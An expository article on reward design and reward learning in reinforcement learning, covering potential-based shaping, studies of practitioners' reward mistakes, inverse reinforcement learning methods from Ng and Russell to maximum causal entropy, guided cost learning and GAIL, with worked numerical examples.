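# Learning and Structuring Reward Functions: Demonstrations, Preferences and Reward Machines

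## Why is it hard to write a reward function by hand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens at each step into a number. For chess, the rule can simply give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For driving a car, walking, or fetching things around a building, somebody has to decide what earns reward and how much, and the agent then optimises whatever that person wrote down. Hand-written reward functions are often wrong, and their writers often don't notice. Three families of methods therefore try to avoid writing the reward function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations, preference-based reward learning fits it to people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, and reward machines build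 it from a formal description of the task's stages.

### The standard model of a task

A robot must fetch coffee from a kitchen and bring it to an office. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (where the robot is and whether it holds coffee), actions (move, pick up, put down), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

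A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions. The trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.0, to the return. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

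Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Suppose delivery gives a reward of 10, ends the episode, and comes ten steps after the pick-up. If a robot at the coffee machine acts as well as possible afterwards, picking up the coffee has a Q-value of about 6.0. Waiting one step first has a Q-value of 0.95 times that, about 5.7. A robot with correct Q-values can choose the action with the highest Q-value without further planning. But Q-values depend on R, so a mistake in R causes errors in the Q-values.

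### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and a loop

A reward given only for delivery is sparse, meaning that almost every step gets no reward. Its advantage is that it specifies only the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote the advice in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook that reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They add that people seldom follow this advice in practice, because sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. A robot that starts with random moves may wander for a very long time before it happens to pick up a cup and carry it into the right room, and until then its rewards give it no way to tell which actions are better.

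So designers make the reward dense by adding intermediate rewards. A common choice rewards the agent according to its distance from the goal. Another is a weighted sum of several terms. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard simulated walking task, whose reward function combines rewards for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort.

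For the coffee robot, the obvious addition is a reward of 1 for each pick-up, but this makes it optimal never to deliver the coffee. A robot that picks up the coffee once and delivers it ten steps later earns 1 + 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 7.0. A robot that picks up the cup and puts it down forever earns 1 every second step, and 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … comes to 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3. An algorithm that learns to keep the robot in the kitchen has therefore correctly optimized the reward it was given.

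A smaller bonus can make delivery the better choice, but how small it must be depends on the distance to the office. The bonus must be under about 0.65 when the office is ten steps away, and under about 0.39 when it is twenty steps away. A bonus that a designer tunes by watching the robot in one building may therefore not work in another.

Real agents have learned the same sort of loop. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way, so it kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres (account reproduced in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

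### Shaping that leaves the task alone

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can be done without changing which policies are optimal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

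Let the potential be 1 while the robot holds coffee and 0 otherwise. The reward for a pick-up is now 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and the reward for a put-down is 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The put-down comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.95, and the loop's total reward is zero. On a delivery run, each step of carrying adds −0.05 and the handover adds −1. After discounting, these penalties cancel the 0.95 from the pick-up, leaving only the 10 for delivery.

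| Reward function | Pick up once, deliver ten steps later | Pick up and put down forever |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 6.0 | 0 |
| Delivery, plus 1 per pick-up | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Delivery, plus potential-based shaping | 6.0 | 0 |

The general proof is short. The optimal Q-values of the original task satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

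Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) as the Q-value. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the task, any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some MDP.

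The guarantee covers which policies are optimal, but how fast the agent learns still depends on a good choice of Φ. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, but the agent is still trying to learn those values, so in practice designers guess. Klassen gives the example of a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent with such shaping makes the same learning updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start out at the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about values, which experience can correct. Shaping does not fix a flaw in the underlying reward. If the designer forgot to penalise spilling, the shaped robot will still learn to spill just as much, and perhaps sooner.

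### How practitioners write rewards

The theorem dates from 1999, but most designers seem to work without it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the reward.

They then watched 30 people write reward functions. In a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, an agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when not thirsty, and it became thirsty again at random. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. A simple correct answer was 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from that. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward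 function whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 also worked with them in opposite corners, which is the same problem the coffee robot had with the distant office.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good it was in itself. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two cases. This is a sensible ranking of the situations, but with these rewards the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step.

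Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning a reward function that suits one algorithm or one set of training settings and does badly with others. They trained agents under 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a loose criterion for overfitting, because a large difference under any one of the three algorithms is enough to meet it. The 53% figure seems more reliable, though it comes from a single toy problem, an hour's work, and a pool of "experts" that included seven undergraduates. It could be higher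 for real tasks, which are harder.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They judged that 13 used shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Of those 13, none of the eight they examined closely discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe. All eight author teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

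Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of particular drives for the reward functions in nine papers. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. They also calculated how many successful trips there must be per crash for driving to score the same as staying parked. If parking is worth 0, arriving 1 and crashing −10, the break-even point is ten arrivals per crash. None of the nine break-even points was safer than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, and even the strictest allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as that estimate. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where such safety standards hardly apply.

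One defence of low crash penalties is that, if the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly scores best by not driving, so it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value during training, as a temporary form of shaping. That seems right to the extent that designers record the true reward separately, which none of the eight papers with shaping explicitly did.

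Checks of this kind are still done by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating a reward function, and judged it impractical to search manually for every behaviour that a driving reward might accidentally encourage.

Newer studies have similar findings. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Participants saw pairs of clips with an expert's choice in each pair, and after every change they saw the return that their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw a score for how well their reward function's ranking of the clips matched the expert's. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the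 group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the group without the score had five members and a standard error of 20 points, which is what one working reward function and four useless ones would produce. It is fairly clear that the task was laborious, since participants adjusted their weights about 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

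Rewards that specialists publish for others to use also have gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mainly compares systems in which language models write the reward code, but it also tests the rewards supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward for walking or crawling, yet two human raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much.

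A better procedure may make reward functions easier to write by hand. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes that designers first list what they fundamentally want, then find measurable outcomes that represent it, and then set the weights. The weights, however, are based on a person's answers about which of two hypothetical outcomes is better, so the designer no longer writes the whole formula by hand.

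With demonstrations, someone steers the coffee robot to the office a few times, and an algorithm works out what reward would make that behaviour a good choice. With comparisons, a person watches two short clips and says which is better, without scoring either. With task structure, the designer still sets the rewards but attaches them to stages, first coffee and then office, so a second pick-up can earn nothing once the coffee stage is over.

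## How can a reward be inferred from demonstrations?

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell inverted the usual reinforcement learning problem by asking which reward function an agent's behaviour appears to optimise. He hoped the answer would help model people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) also credit Russell with arguing that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a policy does.

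The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator by training a network to predict their action in each state. If a coffee robot has copied someone's route to the office and a cabinet then blocks the corridor, the copied actions lead into the cabinet. A reward for delivering coffee still applies, so the robot can use it to plan another route.

### Which rewards make a behaviour optimal?

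*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and that policy is optimal. The reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a vector R with one entry per state. If a₁ is the demonstrator's action in each state, then P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ is the matrix under some other action a.

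The value of following the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if, in every state, a₁ leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. In symbols, P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Suppose an agent in a world with two rooms, a kitchen and an office, can choose either room as its next location. The demonstrator goes to the office and stays there. The office then has value R(office) / (1 − γ), and the kitchen has value R(kitchen) + γR(office) / (1 − γ). The difference is R(office) − R(kitchen), so the condition only requires the office's reward to be at least as high as the kitchen's. Rewards of 1 for the office and 0 for the kitchen satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

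A reward of zero everywhere always makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, because every policy then has a return of zero. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that makes the demonstrated action much better than the next-best one while keeping the rewards small, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Both aims can be written as a single linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

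In the two-room world, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty on their size is light, the programme gives the office 1 and the kitchen −1. The negative reward widens the gap, although nothing in the demonstration suggests that the kitchen is unpleasant. With a heavy penalty, the programme gives both rooms zero again. The inferred reward therefore depends partly on how heavily the designer chose to penalise large rewards. This ambiguity extends well beyond the all-zero case.

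### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, which is easier than finding that reward because the reward can remain unknown.

To get this, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. The designer supplies the features, so only the weights w are unknown. Let μ(π) be the list of expected feature counts for policy π, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The policy's expected return is then w·μ(π).

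Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights w are. If w has length at most 1 and the two lists of counts are a distance ε apart, the expected returns differ by at most ε. The guarantee weakens if the demonstrator cares about something that the features leave out. For example, if no feature records cyclists, a policy can match every count and still drive too close to them. Abbeel and Ng showed that the possible loss grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the features cannot express.

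Their algorithm finds a matching policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its feature counts, and return to step 2.

For example, if the first policy crashes often and the demonstrator never does, step 2 gives collisions a negative weight and step 4 produces a policy that avoids them. That policy may drive on the grass, so the next weights also penalise driving on the grass.

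When the loop stops, no weights remain under which the demonstrator beats every policy by more than ε. At least one policy is therefore within ε of the demonstrator or better under the true weights, though the algorithm does not identify which one. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make its average counts match the demonstrator's. The resulting behavior can look quite unlike the demonstrator's. For example, a driver who spends half of every trip in each of two lanes has the same average lane counts as an agent that flips a coin at the start of each trip and stays in one lane throughout.

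The method's main practical advantage is that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which gave reward. A few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert's actions in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. The test favoured their method, since the expert was optimal and the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features.

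In the less artificial driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where every other car was slower. Of the 15 features, five described the car's position across the road and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The loop ran for 30 iterations per style, and then a person inspected the resulting policies and chose one for each style.

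| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
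| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two demonstrators spent the same share of time in collisions, but their learned weights are very different. For the driver who came back onto the road to hit cars, the collision weight is nearly twice the weight on either the right lane or the right verge. For the driver who ignored other cars, the collision weight is close to zero and the weight on the middle lane is 0.81. So the algorithm separated deliberate crashes from incidental ones, although Abbeel and Ng's theory gives no guarantee about the weights. It is hard to say how well the policies did overall, because there was no true reward to score them with and a person had picked the policy that looked best.

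### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, looks for a single set of weights under which each demonstrated path scores higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's difference from the demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such weights may not exist. If some drivers take the main road between two places and others take the back streets, no reward makes both routes clearly the best. Feature matching still works, but many mixtures of policies produce the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing between them.

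Ziebart and colleagues considered all probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, and chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as matching those counts requires.

Let f(ζ) be the feature counts of a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the feature counts and λ for the total probability, and to set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

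−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths.

The expression θ·f(ζ) is the return of path ζ when the features have weights θ, so the multipliers serve as the reward weights. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its return.

This exponential rule, often called the Boltzmann model after a similar formula in physics, is a behavioural model, an assumption that links a person's reward to what the person does. Under this model, demonstrators can make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward should be rare. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. They suppose that people always choose the best option, but that each option's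 value includes a random part that only the chooser can see. If these random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities follow the same exponential rule from an observer's point of view. On this interpretation, a driver who takes the slow route may have had a good reason that is missing from the features.

To fit the weights, an algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the feature counts that the model expects, so the gradient is

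demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the model's paths contain more local road than the demonstrated ones, the weight on local road goes down. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-probability of the demonstrations has no local maximum below the global one, so repeated small changes to the weights lead to the best fit. At the best fit, the model's expected feature counts match those of the demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

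### A worked example

Suppose two routes to the station differ only in the time spent on local roads, which is 2 minutes on the first and 5 minutes on the second. If 80% of the recorded drivers take the first route and the rest take the second, the demonstrated feature count is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 minutes.

With θ = 0, each route has a probability of 50%, so the expected time is 3.5 minutes. The gradient is 2.6 − 3.5 = −0.9. With a step size of 0.3, θ becomes −0.27. The first route now has a probability of 69% and the expected time is 2.92 minutes, so the gradient is −0.32 and the next value of θ is about −0.37. The steps shrink as θ approaches −0.46. This case also has an exact solution. The ratio of the two probabilities must be 4, so exp(2θ − 5θ) = 4 and θ = −(ln 4) / 3 ≈ −0.46.

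Now the city opens a third route with 3 minutes of local road. The three routes have weights exp(−0.46 × 2), exp(−0.46 × 3) and exp(−0.46 × 5), or about 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum gives a prediction:

| Route | Local road | Share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 minutes | 80% | 53% |
| New | 3 minutes | – | 34% |
| Second | 5 minutes | 20% | 13% |

A copied policy contains only the 80:20 split between the old routes, so it makes no prediction about the new one. The learned reward does, but its prediction assumes that drivers avoid the second route because they dislike local roads. If they avoid it because of a steep hill, the prediction could be badly wrong.

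### Computing the expected counts

The number of paths through a city grows exponentially with their length, so there are far too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected counts in two passes over the road map.

The backward pass starts by giving the destination the number 1. Each road gets exp(reward) times the number at the place it leads to, and each junction gets the sum of the numbers on the roads leaving it. After enough repetitions of these two steps, the number at a junction is the sum of exp(return) over all paths from there to the destination. The probability of taking a road is its number divided by the number at the junction where it starts.

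The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and sends it along the roads in those proportions. The total probability passing through each road is its expected number of visits. Multiplying the visits by the road's features gives the expected feature counts, and hence the gradient.

On a small map, a driver can go from A to B directly, for a reward of −2, or through a junction M. The road from A to M has a reward of −1, as does each of the two roads from M to B. All three paths therefore have a return of −2.

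- **Backward pass:** M gets e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 0.74. At A, the road to M gets e⁻¹ × 0.74 ≈ 0.27 and the direct road gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The driver goes through M with probability 0.27 / 0.41, or two thirds.
- **Forward pass:** Two thirds of the probability reaches M and splits evenly there, so each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies the exponential rule to each action separately. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a) / β), where Q\*(s, a) is the action's optimal Q-value and β sets how random the choices are. The method combines this with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate reward before the demonstrations. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations.

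In the example with two routes, suppose drivers either dislike local roads (θ = −0.46) or don't mind them (θ = 0), with equal prior probability. The first hypothesis gives the short route a probability of 0.8, and the second 0.5. After one trip by the short route, the probability that drivers dislike local roads is 0.8 / 1.3, or 62%. After five such trips in a row, it is 91%. With realistic rewards there are infinitely many candidates, so the algorithm takes a random walk among them and spends more time on the probable ones. It must solve the task again for the candidates it visits, because Q\* depends on the reward.

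Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a range of possible rewards with their probabilities, while the other methods return a single reward. Arora and Doshi describe how a learner can use these probabilities to request more demonstrations in the states where it is most uncertain. The prior also makes the designer's preferences explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's method amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a prior where most rewards are likely to be close to zero.

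However, applying the rule action by action changes the predictions. On the map with the junction M, the best return is −2 for both roads out of A, so each road has a probability of one half. The direct path gets 50% and the two paths through M get 25% each, although all three are equally good. A path loses probability when it passes through places with many good options, which Ziebart and colleagues call label bias. They point out that the path with the highest reward may then not be the most probable, and that the same roads can have different probabilities on the return trip.

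Normalising over whole paths removes this effect but makes the predictions sensitive to trivial forks. In the example with two routes, suppose the first route splits near the end into two side streets that are practically the same. The path model counts them as separate routes and gives 44%, 44% and 11%, so the share of drivers who start out on the first route rises from 80% to 89%. The action-by-action model keeps that share at 80%. Which model is better seems to depend on whether drivers regard the branches as real alternatives.

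### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments. Each path had 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. They used a single set of weights for all destinations, because a driver's preferences stay the same when the destination changes. To save time, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

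They removed trips that were too short, circular or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 for testing. For each test trip, the models received the start and destination and had to predict the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
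| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust describe this result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but 78.8% is the average share of a trip's distance that the prediction matched. Only 53% of trips matched the prediction almost completely. Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from allowing for noisy choices, since the action-by-action model also does this and achieved about five of the six percentage points. Whole-path normalisation had a larger effect on the probabilities, making the drivers' actual routes on average roughly three times as likely as under the action-by-action model.

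That advantage may not be general. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) compared the same kinds of model on trips by Google Maps users. The fastest route exactly matched the whole route taken on 40.3% of car trips. With a simple weighted sum of features as the reward, maximum margin planning matched 42.4%, and the action-by-action and maximum entropy models each matched 45.2%. The action-by-action model also gave the actual routes a higher probability than the maximum entropy model did, the reverse of the taxi result. So there is good evidence that probabilistic models predict routes better than maximum margin planning, but much weaker evidence for normalising over whole paths.

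A probabilistic model can also infer where a driver is going. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each destination by Z(current place → destination) / Z(start → destination), where the Z values come from the backward pass. The ratio is small when the driver has moved in a direction that makes little sense for that destination, so heading west makes eastern destinations improbable. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, used the taxi data to predict the driver's next turn, whole route and destination.

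### When actions have uncertain outcomes

On a road map, a turn always leads to the same street, but when outcomes are random, the 2008 method uses an approximation that multiplies exp(return) by the probability of the outcomes along the path. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risk.

Suppose a safe road has a return of −2, while a drawbridge has a return of 0 if it is down and −4 if it is up, and the two are equally likely. Both options average −2. The model gives the safe road a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14 and the bridge a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.51, so it predicts that 79% of drivers will choose the bridge. If real drivers split evenly, the fitted reward would have to include a penalty for bridges, even though the drivers have no aversion to them.

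Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices and leaves out the randomness in the outcomes. The resulting equations resemble the ordinary Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions

The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The model averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, so the bridge and the safe road each get 50%. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The basic form requires known transition probabilities and a list of all the states, and it solves the whole task again each time the weights change.

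## How does reward inference from demonstrations scale to large problems?

The methods of the 2000s work well on grids and road maps, but two requirements keep them from scaling to tasks such as controlling a robot arm from camera images. A person must choose the features, and the algorithm must solve a reinforcement learning problem again each time it changes the reward.

Choosing features takes expertise. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions an earlier system for learning table tennis whose features include the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow, which someone had to know was relevant. When the input is a camera image, even an expert may struggle to write down useful features.

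The second obstacle is worse when the transition probabilities are unknown. An algorithm with a road map can compute the best routes for a new reward, but a robot without one has to find good behaviour by trial and error for every reward it considers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case the number of interactions this takes grows in proportion to |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. With four actions and twenty steps, |A|ᵀ is about a trillion. Most real tasks are easier, but repeating even an ordinary search dozens of times takes many interactions.

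### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning avoids both obstacles because it copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. But its training data cover only the states the demonstrator visited. A mistake may take the agent to a state it wasn't trained on, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never recovers from one. On average, it spends about 5 steps off course in a task of 100 steps and about 370 in a task of 1,000, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many steps off course. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. In general, the return of a cloned policy with error rate ε can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount proportional to εT², where T is the number of steps in the task.

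This is a worst case, and cloning often does much better. Swamy and colleagues gave it 25 demonstrations of simulated walking tasks that can last 1,000 steps, and it matched the demonstrator. They had to make the tasks harder, by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, to get a useful comparison with other methods. Cloning is probably enough when demonstrations are plentiful and small errors are easy to correct. It is a poor choice when one mistake ruins the rest of the run, or when the agent will meet situations the demonstrations don't cover.

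Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the agent practises in the environment and experiences the results of its own mistakes. The methods below try to keep that advantage with less computation.

### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network that computes a reward from the robot's state. They kept the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory τ with return R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ)) / Z. Fitting the network means maximising

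average R(τ) over the demonstrations − log Z

The difficulty is Z, the total of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Guided cost learning estimates it from M sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) × the sum of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) over the samples

Here q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces τ. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others.

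The estimate is poor if the samples miss the trajectories with high returns, since those make up most of Z. An arm that moves at random will almost never put a plate in a rack. Ideally, q(τ) would be proportional to exp(R(τ)), in which case every sample would give the same ratio and a single one would reveal Z exactly. The sampling policy should therefore favour trajectories with high returns, and reinforcement learning can train it to do so. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

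1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the stock of samples.
2. Adjust the reward network to raise the returns of the demonstrations and lower those of the samples, giving more weight to samples with a large exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).
3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward, with a limit on how much it can change.

So the algorithm runs one policy search and updates the reward along the way, instead of completing a new search for each reward. But if no samples lay near the demonstrations, the network could raise their returns without limit, because doing so did not change the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches, and fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

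With this method, a real robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, without hand-specified features. The method produces both a reward network and a policy, but the reward is not always reusable. For complex tasks with few demonstrations, the network may not learn a reward that is correct everywhere. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the learned policy in that case.

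### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the aim is only to imitate, learning a reward first may be unnecessary. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that inferring a reward and then optimising it produces a policy that visits each state-action pair about as often as the demonstrator does. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every pair. An algorithm can therefore try to match the visit frequencies directly.

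Their method, GAIL, trains a policy together with a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator's output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator and not from the imitator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference to the method.) Training looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

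E[log D(s, a)] over the demonstrator's pairs + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over the imitator's pairs − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ sets how much randomness to encourage. The algorithm alternates between a small update to the discriminator and a small reinforcement learning update to the policy, with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

Once the imitator succeeds, this reward no longer guides it. Suppose the demonstrator visits a pair with frequency x and the imitator visits it with frequency y. The pair contributes x log D + y log(1 − D) to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives x/D = y/(1 − D), so the best discriminator has D = x / (x + y).

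| Visits to a pair | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator three times as often | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Both equally often | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Imitator three times as often | 0.25 | 0.29 |

During training, the rewards draw the imitator towards pairs that it visits too rarely. When the frequencies match, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reusable reward. If a designer used the final reward to train a new agent in a changed building, the agent would have no reason to prefer the office to the kitchen.

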